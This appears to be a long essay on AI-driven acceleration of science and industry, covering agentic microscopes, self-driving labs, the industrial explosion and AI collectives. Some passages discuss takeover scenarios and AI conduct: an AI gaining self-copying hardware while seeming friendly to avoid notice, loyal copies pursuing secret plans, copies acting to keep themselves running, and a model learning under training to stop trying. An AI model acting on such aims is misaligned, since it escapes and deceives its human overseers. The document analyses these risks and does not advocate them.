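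In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make such decisions. They asked agents to prepare a microscope tip until it produced clear images of individual atoms, which can take an expert hours of trial and error. The operator cannot see the end of the tip and has to judge its shape from the images. The same treatment can also have opposite effects. In one run, the first of an agent's two identical voltage pulses made the tip worse and the second sharpened it.

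A human expert first trained the agents as one would train an apprentice. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes without further help. It cut one scan short when it detected a bump that the tip might hit, and it moved to a cleaner part of the sample. Another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in just under two hours even though the motor that moved the tip across the sample had jammed. The researchers had told it about the jam, and it adapted by making shorter moves and checking the result of each. A smaller model given the same instructions failed.

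The agents did worse when nobody told them what was wrong. The researchers bent one tip on purpose without telling the agent. The agent at first reported success, but the operator rejected this. It later noticed a strange pattern in the current and suggested that the tip had a second point, but it never worked out that the tip was bent. The human who took over couldn't get a clear image with that tip either, so the images may not have contained enough information to identify the problem. When the motor first jammed, before anyone had mentioned the jam, an agent concluded that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, and ordered longer moves. Later analysis showed that 6,000 motor steps had moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. In another case the agent couldn't find a clean area, and a person had to turn the sample holder by hand.

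Agents have also run other kinds of microscope. Johnson and Abshire, who work for the microscope maker Zeiss, put 105 versions of an X-ray microscope agent through 53 tests in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026). Nearly every version could carry out simple actions, such as moving a part or taking an image, but most failed several of the long procedures. Doing well on some tasks was also a poor predictor of how a version would do on new ones. The best versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

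Johnson and Abshire had an agent scan a plastic cube and count the holes inside it. The agent moved the instrument reliably using fixed, tested programs, but it was least reliable at finding the holes, for which it had to write new code each time. Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) divided the work in the same way in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*. Their agent decides what kind of measurement would help to answer a scientific question, and conventional software picks the exact spot and moves the tip. In a study of a ceramic, the agent stopped after taking measurements at 13 places because it found that two possible causes always occurred together in that part of the sample, so more measurements there could not separate them.

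None of these agents built anything out of atoms. CBN's method might suit them better than ordinary microscopy, because it replaces one unpredictable tip with many nearly identical molecules, and each outcome produces a recognisable image. An agent that ran the procedure day and night on many instruments could collect far more data than a human team. Somebody would still have to build the instruments, prepare the silicon and supply the liquid helium to cool it.

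### Could a million superintelligences do it?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to titotal's essay soon after it came out. He accepted that ordinary human science would probably not produce a nanofactory in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could work out how to build one in a few years. The two discussed this in stages.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
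|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid factory physically possible? | About 80% | Between 0 and 10% |
| Is some impressive self-copying machine possible, using any material? | About 95% | Above 95% |
| Could a million superintelligences build one within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |
| What would hold them back most? | Experiments or computing power | Experiments |

Their agreement on the second question is weaker than it looks, because Kokotajlo had in mind a programmable factory dramatically more capable than ordinary life. titotal required only that the machine be more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and had no idea how much more impressive it could be. Kokotajlo also gave only a 5% chance that the first powerful nanofactory would use diamondoid, because some other material would probably be good enough and much easier to work with. Yudkowsky joined the discussion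 to say that he broadly agreed and now prefers the phrase "covalently bonded" to "diamondoid".

Kokotajlo's 50% comes from uncertainty about how much research the problem needs. Suppose it needs between as much as people have already done and ten billion times as much, with every tenfold step equally likely. AIs that could do 100,000 times as much as people have done would then have an even chance of success. He admitted that his number was a guess and said that titotal's were too.

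However, a million superintelligences would not increase every input to research equally. Kokotajlo expected the AIs to have plenty of clever ideas, but he was unsure whether they would run short of computing power for simulations or of experimental data to make the simulations accurate. In titotal's view, simulation could never replace experiments, because the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for more than a few particles, and good approximations can take a supercomputer weeks to compute.

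When the CBN team's molecule pulls away from the silicon, either the germanium-carbon bond or the carbon-silicon bond has to break. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds are almost equally strong, with the germanium bond very slightly stronger. Bond strength alone would suggest that the carbon should come away with the tool about half the time or more, but in practice it nearly always stayed on the silicon. A simulation of the whole movement gave the right answer, which is encouraging for Kokotajlo's side. But the team knew which simulation to trust because it could compare the results with the experiment.

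They also disagreed about how fast the experiments could go. According to titotal, the AIs would have to work at human speed if they relied on people in laboratories, and people would need more than a few years to build them an automated one. Kokotajlo thought that people who simply followed detailed instructions could work much faster than scientists do now. With a whole country's help, he said, the AIs could have a specialised automated laboratory in a year or two. In reply, titotal questioned whether a million AIs would cooperate at all, and expected someone in that country to warn the rest of the world.

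The essay's view of what AI can do is badly out of date. In 2023 titotal mostly used AI to speed up coding and to help with bureaucratic applications, and expected it to help a project like the Nanofactory Collaboration produce a few more papers. AI can now do days of that kind of work without help. The essay's remarks about ordering parts, preparing samples and finding out why the last experiment failed have proved much more accurate, as the bent tip and the jammed motor show.

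### Would something else do the same job?

Drexler's design may matter less than an AI's ability to make more machines without human help. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, whose author admits to knowing little physics, argues that an AI could gain that ability by at least three routes. The first is a molecular factory, though not necessarily Drexler's. There are so many possible designs that a proof that none of them could work would have to be extremely general, and evolution has explored only some of them.

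The second route is engineered biology. Even if nothing can outperform living cells at the molecular scale, cells can build large animals, and some of those animals, humans, build power stations. The essay describes a hypothetical artificial species that lives in colonies, as ants do, and instinctively builds nuclear reactors and chip factories. DNA has ample room for the blueprints, since one gram can store about 215 million gigabytes. The third route is to have robots run factories that make more robots and factories, which requires no new biology or chemistry. The essay cites an estimate that their total could double about every five weeks.

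Commenters raised good objections to each of these. Insects show that living things can multiply quickly on simple food, but fruit flies don't do anything as complicated as industrial work. One commenter suggested that a central AI could steer such creatures by radio. They then wouldn't need to think, but someone would still have to design an animal with a built-in antenna and useful tools. Another pointed out that biology offers no obvious way to make computer chips, which an AI would need to keep running. The first superintelligences also might not be clever enough to design such organisms, or molecular machines, until people had built them much more computing hardware.

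Biology could still help with the first route. Drexler and Yudkowsky have suggested using proteins to build a crude first factory, which would then make stiffer machines. This looks more practical than it did in 1986 because AI is already good at designing proteins that bind to a target. But titotal doubts that using proteins would solve the chemical problems, because a floppy protein would hold a tool less steadily than a microscope does, and two reactive tips would still stick together if they touched.

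Robot factories need the fewest scientific discoveries, but they would be hard to hide. One commenter argued that an AI that needed mines, factories and ships would have to seem friendly for years while people helped to build them. People would then have more chances to notice a problem than with an AI that could grow its own hardware in a cupboard.

Making a complete copy is also harder than making most of one. A machine shop can produce most of the parts for another machine shop, but not the electronics, the high-speed steel or perhaps the bearings. It buys those from thousands of other companies. A factory that had to make everything itself would grow more slowly than one that could order parts, so the first self-copying factories would probably depend on the human economy for some supplies, which people could cut off.

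## How fast could laboratories and factories be automated?

Robot factories that copy themselves would need few scientific discoveries, but machines would first have to take over a great deal of physical work. They would also have to do this before research could proceed without waiting for people to do the physical work. The best evidence of progress comes from laboratories, which researchers have been automating for years. Estimates for whole industries rest almost entirely on calculation.

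### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, such as the Chalmers yeast system, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The work goes round in a loop:

1. A program builds a model of how past results depended on the recipe.
2. It uses the model to choose the next recipe, or a batch of them.
3. Robots make the samples.
4. Instruments measure the samples, and software interprets the measurements.
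5. The program adds the results to its model and chooses again.

Many laboratories choose recipes by Bayesian optimisation. The program predicts a result for each untried recipe, estimates how uncertain the prediction is, and favours recipes that look promising or whose predictions are very uncertain. Newer laboratories also use language models to write instructions for the equipment. This requires more reliability than writing text does, because a wrong command can break an instrument or create a hazard (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

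The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes solid materials by heating powders together. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes how the lab tried every pairing of 46 common powders, 1,035 in all. For each pair, a machine weighs out the powders and mixes them with ethanol for ten minutes. A robot arm moves the dried mixture to a furnace and later shakes the product loose with a small ceramic ball. An X-ray instrument then scans the product for eight minutes. Crystals scatter X-rays in particular directions, so each substance gives its own pattern of peaks, and software looks for a mixture of crystals that would produce the measured pattern.

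### Speed, cost and breakdowns

A newer version of the A-Lab works inside a sealed box of nitrogen, because its materials react with air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighing out a sample takes about 19 minutes, mixing it takes 20 minutes, heating it takes 21 hours, and grinding and preparing it for X-rays takes 37 minutes. Two furnaces hold six samples each, so the laboratory can make at most about 14 samples a day. A third furnace would raise that limit, but an AI that chose recipes instantly would not.

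Fei and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5 to look for battery materials, and the laboratory made 352 samples. One of the agents' first 75 proposals (1.33%) produced a sample that was pure enough and conducted lithium well enough, compared with four of their last 75 (5.33%). Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large nearly one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the agents were learning.

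*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the human was doing. If the A-Lab makes 14 samples a day, it would mean that a person makes about one a week. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that any such figure come with the batch length, the number of machines working in parallel, and the cost of failures and retries. The time taken to complete a whole project is easier to judge. In late 2026, Google DeepMind and the company Molecule.one reported that they had invented and confirmed a new chemical process "near-autonomously" in 31 days (*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*).

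Autonomous laboratories are expensive but not out of reach. A 2026 award provided $19.5 million for setting up one autonomous chemistry laboratory that outside researchers can use (UCLA, *Abigail Doyle and collaborators awarded $19.5 million*).

*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review, attributes most breakdowns to clogged dispensers, drifting instruments, ageing chemicals and recipes that no machine could carry out, rather than to the choice of experiment. R&D World describes a test of AutoLabs, a system that turns a chemist's plain-language request into instructions for a robot. The final version loaded correct instructions for four of the five test experiments every time, but the robot fully carried out only two of the five.

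Faults that stop the machines are easy to notice, but *AEGIS* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, warns that runs can also fail silently. If a robot draws up air instead of liquid, the software may record the result as valid even though the intended experiment never happened, and then use it to choose later experiments.

### The work that people still do

At the A-Lab, people ground several of the starting powders by hand because the dispenser could not handle them as supplied. They also dropped six others that were unsafe or absorbed too much water from the air. Some mixtures came out of the furnace liquid or clay-like, and the robots could not pick them up. In the nitrogen-filled version, people still seal the X-ray samples with film and load the cells for the electrical tests. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated these steps but chose not to because of cost, reliability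 and the need to keep the procedure easy to change.

Automated laboratories also need people for repairs. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert, logs in, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. The robot arms often move between fixed positions, so a rack in the wrong place can halt everything.

Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, gave people a camera view and a 3D mouse and asked them to take control of a stalled robot arm. The tasks were to finish moving a glass vial, put back a missing rack, and pick up a vial that had fallen over. The study was small and the faults were staged, so it doesn't show how often real laboratories break down. But it does suggest that the arm is often physically capable of the repair and that the laboratory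 lacks a good enough controller. A sufficiently capable AI could take over from the human operator.

AI could not automate laboratory work quickly everywhere. A laboratory at the University of Nottingham recently combined liquid handling and furnace work in one robotic sequence. Attwood (2026) reports in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* that getting robots to work reliably across such different stages was a key challenge. People also have to design, build and rebuild the laboratory itself. Sisson reports that the A-Lab team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it.

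### The A-Lab's 43 new materials

In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that their laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days out of 58 it attempted, or 43 with some human help. Chemists soon questioned what the laboratory had made and whether any of it was new.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. The most common problem concerned the arrangement of atoms. A computer might predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions, but in the furnace the metals may share those positions at random, which gives a different and often well-known material. The two materials can have almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials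 of this kind. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable, and argued that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out known ones that would explain the same pattern.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this work. The corrected score is 36 of 57.

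This settles in the critics' favour whether the products were new, but not whether the software identified them correctly. Leeman and colleagues believed that it had misidentified the vast majority, whereas the A-Lab team stand by nine in ten of the identifications. The second analysis used the same X-ray patterns as the first, and some of the disputed pairs are hard to tell apart by X-rays. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends a second, independent kind of measurement for this reason.

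The team has since changed its practice. For the 1,035 powder pairs, human experts checked and graded all 1,950 computer analyses, and Walters and colleagues published the raw scans so that others could check them. They still relied mainly on X-rays to identify the products. The checking also makes the process depend on people again. At five minutes per analysis, it would take about four working weeks, and a laboratory 100 times larger would need eight years of an expert's time. Checking could replace the furnace as the bottleneck unless software becomes trustworthy enough to do it.

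### The industrial explosion

Automated laboratories need instruments, robots, chips and electricity, so the speed of research eventually depends on the speed of industry. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how AI could make physical production grow faster and faster. They expect three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI tells people what to do, step by step, and manages their companies. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better organisations, and twofold from people who move into manual jobs after AI takes over office work.
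- **Robot factories.** Robots do all the physical work, including the manufacture of more robots and factories. Their number might at first double in about a year, then faster as robots become cheaper to make.
- **Nanotechnology.** Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as a plausible limit.

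The tenfold gain in the first stage looks optimistic. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, cites data showing that plants near the top of a typical American industry produce about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. The third stage depends on atom-by-atom manufacture or something like it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second stage, which Binder has studied in the most detail.

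### Binder's estimate

Binder starts from the American government's input-output tables, which record what about 400 industries buy from one another. He combines them with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), he asks how fast such an economy could grow if labour were almost free and all its output went into expansion. In compact form:

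x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of each industry's yearly output. Ax is the part that other industries use up as materials and energy, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the largest g.

With a single industry, this reduces to g = (1 − a − d)/b. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment, and requires 75 cents' worth of equipment. That leaves 45 cents to invest, so the industry can grow at 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year, and double in about 14 months. The numbers are invented, but Binder's main result for the whole economy is almost the same, with a doubling time of 1.2 years, or nine months if every plant runs around the clock. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes and there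 would be no one to staff extra factories.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- AI and robots can already do every job that production requires.
- A robot body costs about $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees.
- Factories use the methods of 2017, with no new inventions.
- Plants run as hard as they could in an emergency.
- Mines need twice as much equipment for the same output as they do now.
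- New equipment takes a month on average to enter service, and new buildings take six.
- The economy already consists mostly of heavy industry, and nobody consumes its output.

Some of these assumptions matter less than one might expect. Binder finds that the economy would still double in a little over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much and plants ran no harder than they do today. Consumption matters more, since a plausible amount of it raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2. The first assumption, full automation, matters most, and it can't be tested with the tables. Binder says that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

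A small automated sector would take years to become a large one, even if it doubled annually. Suppose that it starts with 0.1% of the world's industrial capacity and grows only by reinvesting its own output. After five years, it would have about 3% of today's capacity. It would have about half after nine years and equal today's total after ten.

| Case | Doubling time | Time to grow from 0.1% to 100% of today's capacity |
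|---|---|---|
| Production methods redesigned for cheap labour | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| All plants run around the clock | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Round figure | 1 year | 10 years |
| Plants run at emergency pace | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| The same, with consumption | 2.2 years | 22 years |

The first row comes from Part 3 of the series, where Binder lets industries adopt cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and older methods that used more workers and fewer machines. An AI-run sector could also grow faster than the table shows by buying machinery from everyone else, if they were willing to sell.

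### Why his solar design is so much faster

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself faster than its panels can generate as much energy as went into making them. Binder addresses this objection in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), calculating that in an economy run on today's solar farms, the power supply would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, longer than any other industry he lists.

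But manufacturers build today's panels to last 25 years. If the economy doubled every few months, a panel would be a tiny part of the power supply long before it wore out, so making it durable would waste material. Binder therefore designs a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground, staple down and replace after a year. The system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. If we also count the factories that make it and the time to build them, the energy supply could double roughly every 16 days.

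This is a limit on one industry rather than a forecast for the whole economy. The film uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also thinks that robots and chips, which have long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy. The 16 days and the 1.2 years therefore measure different things, and only the 1.2 years is based on methods that factories have already used.

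### Objections and replies

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also predicts a slow start, because the economy now makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. Binder estimates that after AGI arrived, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

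Raw materials look like a lesser problem, and Binder's metal-by-metal estimates support this. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper would get much harder to mine in an economy ten times larger, but aluminium could replace it in most wiring. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown a few times over, and switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a defender of the idea also argued that raw materials have never capped growth before, but this is less convincing because the growth in question would be many times faster than any in history.

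Chips are harder to rule out as a bottleneck. One commenter on Part 1 doubted that anyone could double the output of advanced chips every year, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for the long lead times. He admitted that he had not looked into this in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. This is a weakness of the method, because the tables measure dollars, and a cheap part that only one company can make may stop production as completely as an expensive one.

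Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This works only if people can learn the remaining tasks quickly, which is doubtful for something like maintaining chip-making machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include regulation among nine arguments against very fast growth. Binder expects permits to delay the build-out but not stop it, since any state or country that allowed robot factories would grow much richer than its neighbours. His fastest estimates set the time spent on regulation to zero.

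The most general criticism came from the person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. This seems right about the tables, which measure what machines could do if their owners wanted growth above all. Binder argues separately that competition would make them want it, because after only two years a country that invested everything would have twice the industry of a rival that invested half. That pressure is real, but governments have sometimes accepted slower growth for other reasons.

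### How long would physical research lag behind?

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI has automated most thinking, and to move more slowly. But the delay for research could be shorter than the doubling times suggest, because laboratories are a tiny part of the economy and can expand long before industry as a whole does.

Existing laboratories could speed up almost at once, with AI choosing the experiments and people following its instructions. New automated laboratories would take longer. At the price of the UCLA project, a thousand would cost about $20 billion, which large companies or governments could afford. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and instrument makers would need time to expand. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a large increase in automated experiments one to three years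 after AI can think very fast, provided that it also learns to handle jams, spills and doubtful measurements. Otherwise, the wait could be much longer. Projects that need new power stations, chip plants or particle accelerators would have to wait for industry to grow, which would take at least several years on Binder's figures.

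## Why might many coordinated AIs outperform human organisations?

Building a thousand automated laboratories would take researchers, suppliers, builders and lawyers, and someone would have to keep them all working towards the same result. Large organisations exist to do this, but people in them spend much of their time explaining what they want, checking what others have done and sorting out misunderstandings. The main argument for groups of AIs is that they could do the same work with far less effort spent on coordination.

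### What slows large organisations down

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs, 1,000 make about half a million, and 200,000 (roughly Google's workforce) make about 20 billion. Since nobody can consult everybody, companies arrange people in a hierarchy, in which most people deal mainly with one manager and a few colleagues. This replaces 20 billion possible conversations with 199,999 reporting lines, but it puts layers of management between the people who decide and the people who know what is happening.

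If every manager has eight reports, the first layer below the chief executive has 8 people, the second has 64, and the sixth has room for 262,144. A company of 200,000 therefore needs six layers. Larger teams reduce the number slowly:

| Reports per manager | Layers below the chief executive | Managers needed for 200,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 33,000 |
| 8 | 6 | 25,000 |
| 12 | 5 | 17,000 |
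| 450 | 2 | 450 |

In *Span of Control*, Harter uses Gallup surveys to show that the typical American manager leads only five or six people, although a minority of very large teams pulled the average up to 12.1 in 2025. Managers' time is one limit on team size. Harter recommends giving each employee useful feedback every week, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Even at 15 minutes each, feedback for 160 employees would fill a 40-hour week.

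Each layer also delays information and loses some of it. If every manager passed on 90% of what mattered, only 53% would remain after six layers.

Employees also have their own aims. A manager may hide a failing project, or ask for more staff than the work needs because a bigger team brings promotion. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent has different interests and knows more about the work. Employers respond with audits, bonuses and approval procedures, all of which take time and money.

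When people leave, an organisation loses much of what they know. Experienced staff pass on some of it through coaching, but Fortune (2026) reports that coaching is among the first things managers drop when they have 12 people to manage instead of six.

### What AIs could do differently

Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power. Several of them would relieve these problems.

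Making exact copies of AIs would remove most hiring and training. A company that needs a hundred more good engineers has to find them, outbid other employers and wait while they learn its systems. With AI, it could start a hundred copies of an AI engineer that already knows those systems. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that a firm could copy whole teams that had worked well together. The scarce resource would then be computing power instead of talent.

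Coordinated AIs with shared memory would keep the kind of knowledge that human organisations lose when people leave. A new copy of an AI could start with its predecessor's complete records of a project, including failed attempts that nobody would have put in a report.

Faster communication would reduce the need for layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. If AI managers could each handle 450 direct reports, a company of 200,000 would need only two layers. If each layer passed on 90% of the important information, 81% would reach the top.

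However, somebody still has to read the messages. If 200,000 workers each sent the chief executive a 500-word report every day, that would be 100 million words, more than a hundred times what the leading models of 2025 could take in at once. Copies of the chief executive could read and summarise the reports, but they would amount to a new layer of management. Slow communication also has the benefit of forcing people to work out what matters, and Patel suggests that AI firms might keep some messages short for this reason.

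Shared learning would let one AI's experience improve all the others. If the AIs are identical, developers can average the adjustments that training makes to each copy and apply the result to all of them. Genewein and colleagues caution that an AI may not learn good decision-making from a record of someone else's actions alone. For instance, a copy might see that another had cancelled an order without seeing the information that made this sensible.

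A firm that could start and stop AI workers at will would not have to pay for extra staff between busy periods. It could run 10,000 extra agents for an afternoon, save their memories, and resume them a month later. The firm would save less if it owned the hardware, because idle chips still cost money unless other work can use them.

### Training once and running many copies

A school that doubles its intake has to do about twice as much teaching, whereas a developer trains an AI model once and can then run any number of copies. Epoch AI argues that this "train once, deploy many" property makes output rise faster than computing power. The argument uses this relationship:

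output ∝ I × T^c

Here I is the computing power spent on running copies, T is the computing power spent on training, and c measures how much better training improves the work that each unit of running achieves. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Its worked example compares four models, with computing measured in units of 10²⁶ operations:

| Model | Training | Running copies | Total computing | Output |
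|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model B produces twice as much as A because there are twice as many copies. C also produces twice as much as A, because each copy is better. D combines both improvements, so it produces four times as much as A with twice the computing. If c were only 0.5, D would still produce 2.8 times as much as A.

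Epoch AI acknowledges that this cannot continue forever. Training can substitute for running only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and a large rise in output would lower its price. The formula also assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work. That is reasonable when they work separately, as in answering customers' questions, but less so when they have to coordinate on one project. If extra copies duplicated one another's work as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse think human researchers do, doubling the computing used for both training and running would raise output 3.4-fold instead of fourfold, so output would still grow faster than computing.

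### A company made of copies

Many industries have economies of scale, meaning that larger producers have lower costs per unit. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that companies still stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees.

Mergers between monopolies in different industries show what a larger company could gain. Suppose one monopoly makes a part for $20 and another turns it into a finished product at no extra cost. If the product were free, 100 people would take it, and each dollar added to the price means one fewer buyer. If each monopoly sets its own most profitable price, the part sells for $60 and the product for $80, so 20 people buy it and the companies make a combined profit of $1,200. If they merge and remove the markup on the part, the most profitable price for the product is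 $60, 40 people buy it, and the profit is $1,600. Both customers and owners gain, but the merged company has more people to manage.

Dai expected AGI to remove most of that drawback. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the company would avoid nearly all the costs of differing values, such as supervision, office politics and hidden information. Dai saw no reason, considering only efficiency, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

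Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the main difficulty in the large companies where Shah had worked was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for any one employee to understand, rather than differences in values. Explaining the plan to loyal AIs could also take a lot of effort. Dai answered with the economist Robin Hanson's idea that each division could run like a separate company, while a chief executive looked for the rare cases in which coordinating them would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were probably the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

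Patel uses Google to describe such a company in more detail. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. They review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, and a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they learn. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for this central AI alone, since one good strategic decision might earn billions.

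An AI company could also copy its staff, habits and methods together, and competition could then select the best versions, much as evolution does. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why an exceptional human company does not clone itself and take over every market. Branwen answers that such companies are made of people, who cannot be copied, so even a very good one may lose its culture as staff come and go. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how AI firms will work.

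In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo is less confident that the group would behave like one mind. Ngo expects people to make many copies of any AGI and connect them so that they can share knowledge. The group could then redesign its own rules for debating, reporting and dividing work, which is easier than redesigning a brain. But Ngo thinks one larger mind would probably use the same resources more efficiently, just as a person with a brain twice the size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. Ngo also points out that a group's members might have different goals.

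### What copying does not guarantee

Copying a worker's abilities is enough for some of these advantages. Others also require the copies to want the same outcome.

| Claimed advantage | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thousands of skilled workers at short notice | Copying and enough computing power |
| Training costs spread over many workers | Copying |
| Knowledge that remains when a worker leaves | Copying and stored memories |
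| Fewer layers of management | Fast communication and reports that managers can trust |
| Little auditing or supervision | Shared goals and competent workers |
| Very large companies without internal rivalry | Shared goals |
| A secret plan that no member reveals | Shared goals that conflict with those of the people in charge |

Two exact copies of an AI do not necessarily share a goal. If each wants to keep itself running, they become rivals when there is room for only one. They also compete if each wants its own project to receive the most funding. Copies would cooperate reliably if they cared about the same result, such as their company's total profit, and did not mind which of them achieved it.

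The last row of the table matters most for catastrophic risk. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that a commenter quoted under Dai's post, Nick Bostrom argues that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would find it easier to pursue secret long-term plans. It would have "no disgruntled employees" for a rival to bribe or recruit as informants. But copying would spread honesty as well as it would spread disloyalty. If the original AI would report a conspiracy, every copy would too, so plotters would have trouble finding a second member.

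Copies may also become less alike over time. A commenter on Ngo's essay listed nine degrees of similarity between AIs. At first, two copies are identical bit for bit. After a week of different work, they have the same neural network but share only some memories. If developers then train each one further for its own job, the networks differ too. After a year, a copy that negotiates with suppliers and one that cuts costs might disagree about what the company should do, as the heads of human departments often do.

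A company could prevent drift by regularly replacing its workers with fresh copies of the original, but the copies would lack what the workers had learned on the job. Patel proposes continually merging the workers' knowledge into the central AI, which is one of the most speculative parts of the essay, especially for workers that have received different training. Correcting a whole group by further training could also be difficult. Ngo describes how one member's first attempts at a new skill can disrupt the others and lower the group's score, so the member learns from the training to stop trying.

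### Do copies bring enough variety?

People gain from working in groups partly because they divide the work and partly because they think differently. Copies of an AI can also divide the work, and Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of AIs often gain their efficiency this way. They add that nobody yet knows how much near-identical AIs could gain from combining their ideas.

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page built a simple model to show why differences between problem-solvers help. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes it as a search around a circle of possible solutions, each with a random value. One searcher might always check the solutions 1, 5 and 12 places ahead and move if it finds a better one. If none of the three is better, it gets stuck. A copy would get stuck at the same point, but a searcher that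 checks 2, 7 and 9 places ahead might find a better solution, and the first could then continue from there. In this model, a varied team of middling searchers can beat a team of the best individuals, who tend to search in similar ways.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, apply this reasoning to AI and add that varied groups are slower to abandon good ideas. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept investigating and in 1984 published decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible. If one AI had found the 1954 study convincing, a million copies of it would probably have been convinced too.

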